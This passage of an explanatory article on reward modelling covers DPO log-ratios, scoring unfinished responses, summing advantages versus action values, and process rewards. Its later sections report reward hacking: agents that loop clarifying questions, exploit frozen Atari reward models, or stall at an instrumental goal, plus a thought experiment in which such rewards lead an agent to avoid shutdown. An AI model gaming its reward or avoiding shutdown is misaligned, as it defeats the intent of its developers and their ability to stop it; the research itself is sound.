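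The objection is correct about the identity. The log-ratios are connected to people only through the fit to their choices, and Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determines how close the learned advantage is to the true one. Developers can test the fit by checking whether the implicit reward ranks new pairs of responses as labellers do. An implicit reward fitted to the reversed labels would fail this test at once. The identity is still useful after the test, because developers can use it to work out what kind of quantity the fitted numbers are and when it makes sense to add them up.

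But even a perfect fit would not show what the labellers were judging. Suppose one group judges the opening move in the example by immediate reward and another by Q*. With β = 0.2, DPO would give the first group's model implicit rewards of 0.13 for guessing and −0.47 for asking, and the second group's model −0.29 and 0.11. Both pairs reproduce their labellers' choices exactly. Both are also valid regularised advantages, the first for a conversation that ends after one response and the second for one in which the user replies. In either case, the log-ratio is mathematically an advantage that accounts for the later tokens of a response. Whether it also accounts for later turns depends on whether the labellers did.

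## Whether reward models can score unfinished responses

In theory, DPO's log-ratios measure how much each token improves a response's prospects. An ordinary reward model can also score a *prefix*, meaning the first part of a response, although its loss never trains that score. If the score is a value, it should equal the score that the finished response can be expected to get:

score of prefix = average score of the finished responses that begin with it

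For example, if half of a prefix's completions score 1 and half score 3, the prefix should score 2.

### Three targets for a prefix

The average final score depends on who finishes the response, since a good writer can turn a weak opening into a good response. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that researchers have trained models to predict. The first is the expected final score if a particular language model writes the rest, which is V for that model. The second is the score of the best possible completion, which is V*. The third is the chance that the finished response will be preferred to a competing one.

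In an example adapted from theirs, prefix A leads half the time to a response that scores 6 and half the time to one that scores −6. Prefix B always leads to a response that scores 4.

| Target | Prefix A | Prefix B | Better prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0 | 4 | B |
| Best completion | 6 | 4 | A |
| Chance of beating the other | 44% | 56% | B, narrowly |

The last row assumes Bradley-Terry choices. A's good completion beats B's about 88% of the time, and its bad one almost never does.

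Rashid and colleagues favour scoring a prefix by its best completion, arguing that a score meant to improve a language model should not depend on that model's current behaviour. But PPO's critic has to predict what the current model will do, and policy improvement relies on that kind of estimate. The best completion is also not very informative if a model can nearly always correct a bad opening, because most prefixes then have a good completion. KL-regularised training needs a value between the best completion's score and the current model's expected score. The soft maximum Vᵦ of prefix A is about 5.3 at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 10, so which prefix is better depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

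### What the usual loss leaves open

These distinctions matter in practice for *reward-guided decoding*, which steers a language model without retraining it. At each step, the decoder takes the most probable next tokens, often the top ten, and appends each one to the text so far. The reward model scores the results, and the decoder chooses a token using

adjusted score = log-probability of the token + weight × score of the text including the token

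A method called ARGS used an ordinary reward model to score unfinished responses, or prefixes. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give prefixes arbitrary scores. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so two reward models that score those identically have the same loss, even if their scores for prefixes differ. For example, a reward model could score every finished response correctly and every prefix 0. Using it to guide a language model would not change how the language model writes until the last token.

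The theorem describes what the loss determines, not what a trained network does. The network uses the same weights for every text, so some of what it learns about finished responses may carry over to prefixes.

To remove the ambiguity, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes too. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and assume that the prefix of the preferred response is also preferred. Their lemma shows what a flexible enough network learns from unlimited data of this kind:

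σ(score of first prefix − score of second prefix) = chance that the first prefix's completion is preferred to the second's

An unfinished response's score is its chance of beating a rival, which depends on which completions happen to be in the data. The 2025 paper gives an example with three comparisons. The best response beats a rival, but two bad responses with the same opening as the best one lose to that rival. The shared opening wins one comparison out of three, so it scores below the rival's opening even though it can lead to the best response.

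A chance of winning also gives little information about the size of the win. This matters little when all the completions have similar scores, because σ is almost a straight line near zero. For prefixes A and B, however, a 4-point gap in expected score becomes a gap of only 0.24.

Training on prefixes still improved decoding. Rashid and colleagues had a small GPT-2 model summarise Reddit posts and rated the summaries with a separate reward model. The average rating was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with their method, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with PPO. GPT-4 preferred their summaries to those from ARGS 73% of the time. On dialogue, ARGS scored −0.97 and their method −0.88, a difference smaller than the standard error.

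The ARGS result on summaries also suggests that an ordinary reward model's prefix scores are not arbitrary in practice. Some of the gain may have come from how tokens were chosen, since ARGS always took the highest-scoring token while the unguided model sampled at random. In a translation test where the unguided model also took its top token, ARGS lowered the average quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, although the margins of error overlapped.

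The 2025 paper instead trains its reward model to score a prefix by its best completion. Each prefix's score is trained to match the highest score among its one-token extensions, which passes the best completion's score back to the earliest prefixes. The model also scores every possible next token at once, which cut the average time to write a summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

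In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a paper from Meta, Nikulkov (2026) measured how well reward models judge unfinished responses. The models scored the first half of each response in a pair, and Nikulkov counted how often the half from the preferred response scored higher. Ordinary reward models were right 48–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same models were right 84–94% of the time on complete responses.

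The paper's title is therefore true only of reward models trained in a new way, which Nikulkov calls temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). It uses the same network and the same comparisons, but adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

lookahead term = sum over tokens of (score at this token − final score)²

smoothness term = sum over tokens of (score at this token − score at the next token)²

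The lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. In both terms, training holds the later score fixed, so the earlier score moves towards it.

The guess that minimises squared error is the average outcome. If a prefix is followed equally often by final scores of 1 and 3, that guess is 2, which is the value we wanted. The lookahead term has the same form as *Monte Carlo* value learning, which moves every earlier estimate towards the final outcome once it is known. The smoothness term matches *temporal-difference* learning, which moves each estimate towards the next one, so the final score gradually influences estimates all the way back to the start. Nikulkov adds that most tokens are filler, so neighbouring scores should usually be close anyway.

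An ordinary critic learns from rewards that the training environment supplies. TCRM has no such rewards for its preference data, so it uses its own final score as the target. Any error in its scores for complete responses therefore spreads to its scores for unfinished ones.

Nikulkov trained on 90% of a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested on the rest. The next table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly from the first half of each response, then from the whole response.

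| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | 88.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 84.7 / 92.5 |

TCRM improved prefix scores for every base model and barely changed accuracy on whole responses. The improvement in prefix scores was small for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and large for the biggest models.

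The implicit-reward models' results are evidence for the token-level theory of DPO. These models were trained only on comparisons of whole responses, yet they ranked 74–80% of pairs correctly from the first half of each response. We would expect this if a prefix's log-ratios add up to a measure of its value. The models were less accurate than the others on whole responses, so they are a worse choice for developers who mainly need a final score.

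The 88.9% figure partly reflects the dataset, where the first halves of two responses often show which response is better. With Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM ranked 76.1% of first halves correctly on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, and 66.1% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The ordinary reward model ranked about 53% correctly on each.

Individual scores also became easier to interpret. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored an answer that had 10 where 8 should have been. TCRM's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. The ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout.

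The added terms need small weights to preserve accuracy on whole responses. When Nikulkov used only the lookahead term and raised its weight to 1, this accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. The paper's tables show that a model whose final score could change got 83.8% at the same weight, which contradicts Nikulkov's claim that holding the final score fixed protects accuracy.

### How close the scores come to a true value

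Nikulkov ran three checks on whether TCRM's prefix scores are averages of the final score. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the prefixes got longer. Perfect forecasts would show the same pattern, because no one can know at the start which response will be preferred.

The typical error also shrank towards the end of the response but did not reach zero. The score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token, because until then the response could still add something right or wrong.

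The last check is the strongest evidence against treating TCRM's scores as exact expected values. A perfect forecast reflects all the available information, so its errors should be unrelated to the forecast itself. TCRM's errors were related to its forecasts, because prefixes with high scores tended to finish even higher than predicted. Nikulkov concludes that the scores are only approximately expected values.

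TCRM's scores for unfinished responses were accurate enough to be useful in PPO. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with one frozen TCRM network supplying both the final reward and the value estimates. This reduced peak memory per GPU by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 GB, and time per training step by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A variant that kept training a small add-on to the value model saved the same amount of memory but no time.

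The evidence that response quality did not drop is stronger for the variant with the add-on. On 1,000 prompts, an AI judge preferred that variant's responses 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%, a difference well within chance. For the fully frozen version, Nikulkov reports only that a separate reward model gave it similar scores.

A frozen TCRM predicts how the writers of the training data would finish a response, while PPO needs a prediction of how the current model would finish it. This mismatch evidently did little harm in this run. TCRM also had an advantage at the start, because an ordinary critic needed 20–30 steps to become accurate. But the design works only if the KL penalty is left out of the token rewards, as it was here. Otherwise the critic would also have to predict future penalties, which TCRM is not trained to do.

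### Training a value model in place of a reward model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* and remove the separate reward model from PPO. They argue that the critic learns only from the reward model, which was itself trained on a fixed set of preferences. Training the critic during PPO therefore adds no new human judgements, and developers could train a value model on the preferences from the start. They call the two routes "informationally equivalent".

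Its proof supports a narrower claim. It assumes that the value derived from the reward model and the value trained directly are both close to the current policy's true action value. It then shows that they give nearly the same policy updates, as any two accurate estimates of the same quantity would. The difficult part is showing that a value model trained in advance will be accurate for a policy that keeps changing, and the proof assumes this.

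The phrase "no new information" is also incomplete, because PPO collects new text that shows how the current model tends to finish its responses, though it collects no new human judgements.

The method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), is meant to supply this missing information. Its value model takes as input the prompt, the prefix, and sample questions and answers from a policy, which can indicate how that policy behaves. It learns by temporal differences, with a reward of zero until the last token and no discounting. Huang, Wang and colleagues then freeze it and use its output for each token as the advantage in PPO. They do not subtract a state value, which should leave the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier.

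The final reward comes either from scores attached to the responses or directly from preferences, with +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. Preference labels gave slightly better accuracy on test pairs than score labels (67% against 64%). They also train the model to predict a prefix's chance of winning instead of its expected score, because if a share p of the prefix's completions won their comparisons, the average label is 2p − 1.

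DVPO matched or beat the alternatives on standard tests of chat quality. The table gives results on Arena-Hard for four starting models.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |

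For the 8-billion-parameter base model, DVPO used 23% less memory than PPO and took 32% less time per step. It was also 17% faster than GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also compared their value model with PPO's critic. The Llama value model ranked 68.1% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and the critic ranked 60.6% correctly. The test favours the value model, because the critic had learned to predict the results of one policy's own responses and the test pairs came from other models. The result still shows that a network trained to estimate values can rank responses from many sources.

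On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the Llama value model did better than an ordinary reward model on difficult chat (67.5% against 58.5%) and reasoning (79.2% against 65.4%), but worse on easy chat (88.3% against 95.5%) and safety (66.8% against 73.9%). Training a model to score prefixes therefore makes it worse at scoring some whole responses, a problem TCRM largely avoided by keeping the Bradley-Terry loss for the final score.

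### Using a reward model as the critic

An earlier experiment compared the two kinds of network in the same job. Developers usually delete the critic after PPO, but in *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used it to guide decoding. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose moves. Before writing each token, it explores possible continuations, uses the critic to evaluate the partial texts, and favours the token whose continuations it explored most.

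They then replaced the critic with the reward model. One task was to continue a negative opening in a positive tone. PPO alone succeeded 52.4% of the time, search with the reward model 81.0%, and search with the critic 86.7%. Search with the critic also produced more fluent text.

On chatbot responses, search with the reward model did not help. The average reward was 1.718 for PPO alone, 1.700 for search with the reward model and 1.753 for search with the critic.

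The difference between the tasks probably comes from what the reward models had to judge. For tone, a sentiment classifier scored continuations of at most 20 tokens, and half a sentence can already sound positive. The chatbot's reward model had learned from comparisons of complete responses of up to 256 tokens, and half an answer may not show whether the full answer will be helpful.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to expect the critic to do better. It was trained on partial texts, and it has learned how this particular policy tends to continue them. Their experiment does not separate the two. Nikulkov's results suggest that training on partial texts accounts for much of the benefit, since a frozen TCRM was trained on partial texts but never on the policy's own writing.

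### Why partial scores can still be useful

Other researchers have found a use for ordinary reward models' scores on partial responses. *Best-of-N* decoding generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that work by abandoning weak responses early. Its method starts thousands of responses at once. Whenever the GPU is about to run out of memory, the method scores the partial responses, discards a fixed share with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.

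With a Llama 3 model, this method reached scores on one GPU that ordinary best-of-N needed 16–32 GPUs to reach. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an outside judge, also favored the method's responses. Averaged over three language models, it preferred them to the best of 120 responses 66% of the time, while it preferred the best of 3,840 responses to that same baseline 63% of the time.

In one example, the prompt asked how to steal money from a bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when finished, while a response that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and then −0.50. The example used 1,000 sampled responses. Dropping every response that scored lower at token 256 than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85% of the tokens, although the winner's score at that point could not be known in advance.

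*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) likewise found that an ordinary reward model's partial scores correlate with its final scores, and that the correlation rises as the response gets longer. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports stable rankings after a third of a mathematical solution, but it used a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps.

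These results are compatible with Nikulkov's because discarding weak responses is easier than choosing between two. Suppose that partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution, and that partial scores put 60% of random pairs in the right order, like the best of Nikulkov's ordinary models. The correlation between partial and final scores is then only about 0.31. But the best of 1,000 final responses has about an 85% chance of having a partial score in the top half, because its final score is so far above average. If partial scores ordered only 52% of pairs correctly, that chance would be 58%, barely better than the 50% from discarding responses at random.

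How well the score of an unfinished response predicts the final score also depends on where the text stops. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cut responses where the language model's uncertainty about the next token is high, which usually marks the start of a new idea. Scores for these complete pieces of text correlated with final scores much more strongly than scores for pieces of a fixed length did. They infer that an ordinary reward model approximates the value function at such points.

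A correlation does not establish that the scores are value estimates. A value function has to get the size of the scores right as well as their order, and Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average. Under a true value function, the average score would stay constant while the model writes, because the early scores would already include any expected rise. Both scores in Sun and colleagues' example also rose by the end.

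The simplest explanation is that an ordinary reward model scores a prefix as if it were a short, complete answer. The prefix of a good response would then score poorly because it is unfinished, but still higher than the prefix of a harmful one. Such scores can help compare responses of equal length to the same prompt. They are unreliable for comparing finished responses with unfinished ones, which speculative rejection does whenever some responses end early. Sun and colleagues expect that reward models trained as value functions would be "much more accurate" for their method.

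An ordinary reward model is therefore not a value function over tokens, but developers can train such a value function from the same comparisons. Like DPO's log-ratios, it accounts for later turns only if the labellers considered them when comparing responses.

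## What happens when scores are added up over many steps

A developer who trains on one response at a time gets the same model from Q* as from A*, because for any given prompt the two differ only by a constant. Training on whole conversations can instead maximise the sum of the scores over several turns. The constants then matter, because the model partly controls how many turns there are, and so how many constants are added to the sum.

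### Asking more than one question

In the example of the ambiguous question, suppose the assistant asks n clarifying questions before it answers, where n is at least 1. Each question costs 0.1 and the answer earns 1.0:

true return = 1.0 − 0.1n

The assistant should ask once, for a return of 0.9. Now suppose that a reward model has learned Q* perfectly and a developer treats its scores as rewards. Every question scores 0.9, including the repeated ones, and the answer scores 1.0:

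sum of Q* = 0.9n + 1.0

Each extra question adds 0.9 to the total, so the assistant does best by asking forever and never answering. With A*, the first question scores 0, each repeated question scores −0.1, and the answer scores 0:

sum of A* = −0.1(n − 1)

Asking one question is again best. This total is always 0.9 below the true return, where 0.9 is V* at the start of the conversation, so the total and the true return rank all conversations in the same order.

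The result depends on the zero point, which comparisons within a prompt cannot determine. If we add 0.2 to every advantage in the clarified state, asking again scores 0.1 and answering scores 0.2. Answering still leads by 0.1, so the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons of single responses does not change. But the total becomes 0.1n + 0.1, which once again grows with every extra question.

| Questions before the answer | True return | Sum of Q* | Sum of A* | Sum of A* with 0.2 added in the clarified state |
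|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | −0.9 | 1.1 |

An added constant that is too low can also do harm. If it is below −0.4, the assistant guesses immediately to avoid entering the clarified state. Any constant between −0.4 and 0.1 leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Discounting does little to fix the problem with using Q* as the reward. In the clarified state, answering now scores 1.0, while asking once more and then answering scores 0.9 + γ. The assistant therefore answers right away only if γ is below 0.1, which is close to training on one response at a time.

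The KL penalty helps more, at least with small errors. If β is 0.2 and the reference model is equally likely to ask or answer, a model that always asks incurs a penalty of about 0.14 per turn. The 0.9 per turn from Q* exceeds this penalty, so the model can still raise its total without limit. The 0.1 from the shifted advantages is less than the penalty, so the optimal policy eventually answers. But in the clarified state it asks again 82% of the time, compared with 30% if it sums the correct advantages. It therefore asks an average of 4.7 unnecessary questions instead of 0.4.

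### Why advantages can be added up

Engineers often give an agent extra rewards for making progress, and this caused a similar problem long before language models. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describe a robot footballer whose designers wanted it to score goals but also rewarded it for getting the ball. The robot touched the ball over and over and never tried to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and pay the agent for the change in it:

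extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

This is *potential-based shaping*. With no discounting, the extra rewards over an episode add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero at the end, the total depends only on where the agent started. An agent that loops back to the same state gains no extra reward from the loop.

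The same is true with discounting. Shaping lowers the optimal action value of every action in a state by Φ(state), so it cannot change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. They trace some well-known failures of reward design to such additions.

If the potential is V*, the shaped reward is

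reward + γ × V*(new state) − V*(old state)

If each action has only one possible result, the shaped reward equals A*. Otherwise, it equals A* on average over the possible results. In the example, the first clarifying question has a shaped reward of −0.1 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0, and a repeated question has −0.1 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.1.

Q* lacks the subtraction, so it adds V* for the state that each question leads to and never removes it when the assistant moves on. After n questions, the total score is the true return plus n times the clarified state's value of 1.0, or (1.0 − 0.1n) + 1.0n = 0.9n + 1.0. The extra 0.2 in the shifted advantages is also a reward for being in a state, and the assistant receives it again with each repeated question.

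DPO's token-level log-ratios also have the shaped form, with the regularised value Vᵦ as the potential, so the intermediate values of Vᵦ cancelled when we added the log-ratios up over a response.

### Learned advantages in gridworlds

If labellers judge by regret, a reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A*. A developer who sums its scores is then unintentionally using a shaped reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines how well the learned approximation of A* works as a reward.

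Maximizing the sum of exact advantages gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward. The highest A* in every state is 0, so the highest possible total is also 0, and only optimal policies reach it.

Shaping also made learning faster. In 100 simulated gridworlds, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed less experience with A* as the reward than with the true reward. With an approximation of A* learned from 100,000 simulated preferences, it needed an amount between the two. Still, the paper recommends a "greedy" agent, which takes the action with the highest score and needs no reinforcement learning.

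In some states, the highest score from a learned approximation may not be 0. To test whether this was the only cause of the problem, the researchers shifted the learned scores in 90 small gridworlds so that the highest score in each state was exactly 0. Agents that summed the shifted scores then performed the same as greedy agents. The researchers advise against using this fix in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return. It would also be hard to apply to language, since finding the highest score for a prompt requires searching every possible response.

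Their alternative changes the data. They let segments continue after the episode has ended, in a final state where nothing happens and every step has a reward of 0. To see why this helps, consider two three-step segments that begin in the clarified state:

- The assistant answers, and two empty steps follow.
- The assistant asks again and then answers, and one empty step follows.

The correct advantages add up to 0 for the immediate answer and −0.1 for the other segment, so labellers who judge by regret slightly prefer the immediate answer. If 0.2 is added to every score in the clarified state, the totals become 0.2 and 0.3, which predicts the opposite preference. The added 0.2 no longer cancels because the immediate answer spends one step in the clarified state and the other segment spends two. Training can therefore detect the error, provided the developer fixes the score of an empty step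 at 0.

In 30 gridworlds, adding such segments moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, although not all the way. Agents that summed the scores did badly without these segments and much better with them, while greedy agents did well either way. (One figure caption credits the improvement to the greedy agents, but the main text and an appendix agree that it was the summing agents that improved.)

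The researchers then asked when summing and greedy agents behave differently. They hypothesized that this depends on *loops*, segments that start and end in the same state. In the example, asking again in the clarified state is a one-step loop. It scores −0.1 with the correct advantages, 0.1 with the shifted ones and 0.9 with Q*. An agent that sums the scores never finishes if the best loop in an environment has a positive total, because it can always repeat that loop, but it does finish if every loop has a negative total. Whether each tendency helps or hurts depends on whether the agent ought to finish the task.

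They ran 1,080 comparisons on 90 gridworlds of at most ten squares, varying the number of preferences, the length of the segments and the noise in the simulated choices. In a third of these gridworlds, never finishing was the best behaviour. Summing and greedy agents performed equally well in 1,005 comparisons. Of the other 75, 73 fitted the hypothesis, and in the remaining two both agents were close to optimal.

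The fit is very good, but it is not an independent test, because the hypothesis came from a close study of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones it was tested on. The researchers also don't know what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so a developer cannot predict the bias. They simulated all the preferences from the regret account, too. The paper concludes that summing learned advantages often works, but frequently introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

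### A state worth passing through

Marklund and colleagues reach a much harsher verdict about scores that contain a forecast. They construct an environment with three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
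- The *terminal goal* has a large reward of M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The process never ends, and the aim is to maximize the average reward per step. The best policy always tries to move. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

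In a process that never ends, V* measures how much more reward than the long-run average an agent can expect to collect starting from a state. If we set V* to 0 in the common state, it is 16.8 at the instrumental goal and 18.9 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a high value because the large reward is one step away.

Suppose a developer uses V* as the reward. Staying at the instrumental goal earns the agent 16.8 at every step, while going round the cycle earns only about 2.1 per step, because the agent spends most of its time in the common state. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

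A small amount of V* in the reward can be enough to make the agent stop at the instrumental goal. Suppose the score is a weighted average of the true reward and V*. With the numbers above, the agent stops there once V* has a weight of about 13%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.2% is enough.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum weight on V*, however small, the agent adopts the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof shows, for example, that if the weight is at least 10%, an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough.

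A second theorem applies this result to learned scores. If people forecast accurately and the standard method learns V*, apart from a constant, then the weight on V* is 100% and the result no longer requires an extreme environment. With ε = 1/15, we get the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.08.

These theorems cover only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in any environment with two properties:

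- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The assistant can collect the 1.0 for a good answer only once, but it can return to the clarified state any number of times by asking the clarifying question again, losing 0.1 each time.

They suggest that the same mechanism could make an agent avoid being shut down. If its user wants it to shut down, steps towards shutdown have a high value, so an agent that earns a score for each such step could keep taking them and never shut down. This is a thought experiment, as is much of their discussion of realistic environments, but they also cite a case from a video game.

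### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Their example is the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent described earlier, which stayed at the top of a ladder, where its learned reward was high, instead of going on to the key. The top of the ladder seems to correspond to the instrumental goal in their theorem.

Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), attribute this case to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and describe the labellers as human. But the 2017 paper reports a different failure, in *Pong*. An agent trained on a reward model that no longer received new labels learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies.

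The case in *Montezuma's Revenge* comes from a later paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which added this game and two others because they are hard to explore. The reward model took the last four frames of the game as input, but not the agent's action. The researchers trained it on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and normally kept adding comparisons while the agent learned.

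Ibarz and colleagues tested the finished reward models by freezing the best one for each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Hero* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their predicted reward rose while their game score fell. The researchers attribute this to loopholes in the learned reward and link to videos of the behaviour.

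The frozen models apparently learned from a program that picked whichever clip had earned more points in the game, since the researchers chose each model from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. Such a program makes no forecasts, so the high reward at the top of the ladder must have a cause other than people foreseeing the key.

Imprecise timing is a likely explanation. The loss uses only the total reward for a clip, so frames shortly before a success can receive some of the credit for it. Ibarz and colleagues say that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals, and that agents could exploit this. If so, a score can look like a value even though the labels express only reward. The ladder example still shows an agent getting stuck by summing such scores, but it is weak evidence that labellers forecast.

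The paper's experiments with human labels are better evidence for that. The contractors had instructions to judge only what they could see happen in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In *Beamrider*, human labels worked better than the program's, probably because people's guidance happened to shape the reward well.

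Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen. With continuing feedback, labellers could penalise a new exploit once the agent used it often. Standard RLHF keeps the reward model fixed during training, so it lacks this protection unless developers collect new comparisons and retrain the model.

### State, action and the missing subtraction

The two papers reach different conclusions largely because the score in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* can depend on both the state and the action, while the score in Marklund and colleagues' paper depends only on the state.

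In the three-state environment with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, A* at the instrumental goal is 0 for moving on and −2.1 for staying, so an agent that sums A* moves on, as it should. A function of the state alone cannot produce these numbers. It gives the instrumental goal the same score whether the agent has just arrived or has been there for a thousand steps, and it cannot subtract the value of the state the agent came from.

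A score can depend on the action and still cause problems when summed. Q* does, and summing it makes the assistant ask questions forever. When people compare actions only within a state, the data doesn't determine what constant to add to all of that state's scores. A function of state and action can use any constant for each state, including −V*, which turns Q* into A*. If the score depends only on the state reached, two routes to the same state must have the same score, so the constants can't be chosen independently and V* can't be subtracted.

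A language reward model can represent A*, just as a function of state and action can, even though it reads the prompt and the response as one text. That text includes the earlier turns, so the network has access to the information the assistant had before its latest response. For example, a conversation with two clarifying questions is a different text from a conversation with one.

Ordinary training does not force a reward model's scores to equal either V* or A* across prompts, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. Even if labellers judged perfectly by regret, the scores would be A* plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The closest match to this case is the gridworld experiment with approximate advantages and no steps after termination.

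The constants then depend on how the network generalises from one prompt to another. If it gives high scores to any conversation that is going well, the constants will behave like values. If its scores mainly reflect what the latest response adds, the scores will be closer to advantages. The usual step of shifting the average score to zero doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same number for every prompt. A developer could check by sampling many responses at each turn. As the conversation's prospects improve, the best score should rise if the scores are action values and stay about the same if they are advantages.

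An assistant can word each clarifying question differently and still get a similar score every time, so it can keep adding to its total even though the conversation never returns to exactly the same text. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until they recover. If each short success adds to the score, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist may get the highest total by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

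Comparing finished conversations of different lengths would help expose such errors, as the steps after termination did in the gridworlds. In the clarifying example, a conversation with one question has a true return of 0.9 and one with five questions has a true return of 0.5, so labellers would tend to prefer the shorter one. The shifted advantages add up to 0.2 for the shorter conversation and 0.6 for the longer one, which predicts the opposite preference. Training on the totals would correct the shifted advantages.

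## Step scores in reasoning: correctness, value or progress

Scores can also add up within a single response. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, and some developers use these scores as rewards in training. The effects are easy to measure in mathematics because a program can check the final answer. Researchers can also estimate the value of an unfinished solution by having a model complete it many times.

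Process reward models share a design, but developers train them on different labels, so a step's score may estimate whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to succeed from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

### Three labels for one solution

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price, so the coat costs $54. A model restates the problem, works out the reduced price as $60, wrongly subtracts 10% of the original $80, and answers $52. In this invented example, a second model finishes the solution eight times from each point to get the success rates.

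| Step | Correct? | Success rate after the step | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 4 of 8 (0.50) | – |
| Restates the problem | Yes | 4 of 8 (0.50) | 0 |
| Takes 25% off, leaving $60 | Yes | 6 of 8 (0.75) | +0.25 |
| Takes off 10% of $80, leaving $52 | No | 2 of 8 (0.25) | −0.50 |
| Answers $52 | No | 0 of 8 (0) | −0.25 |

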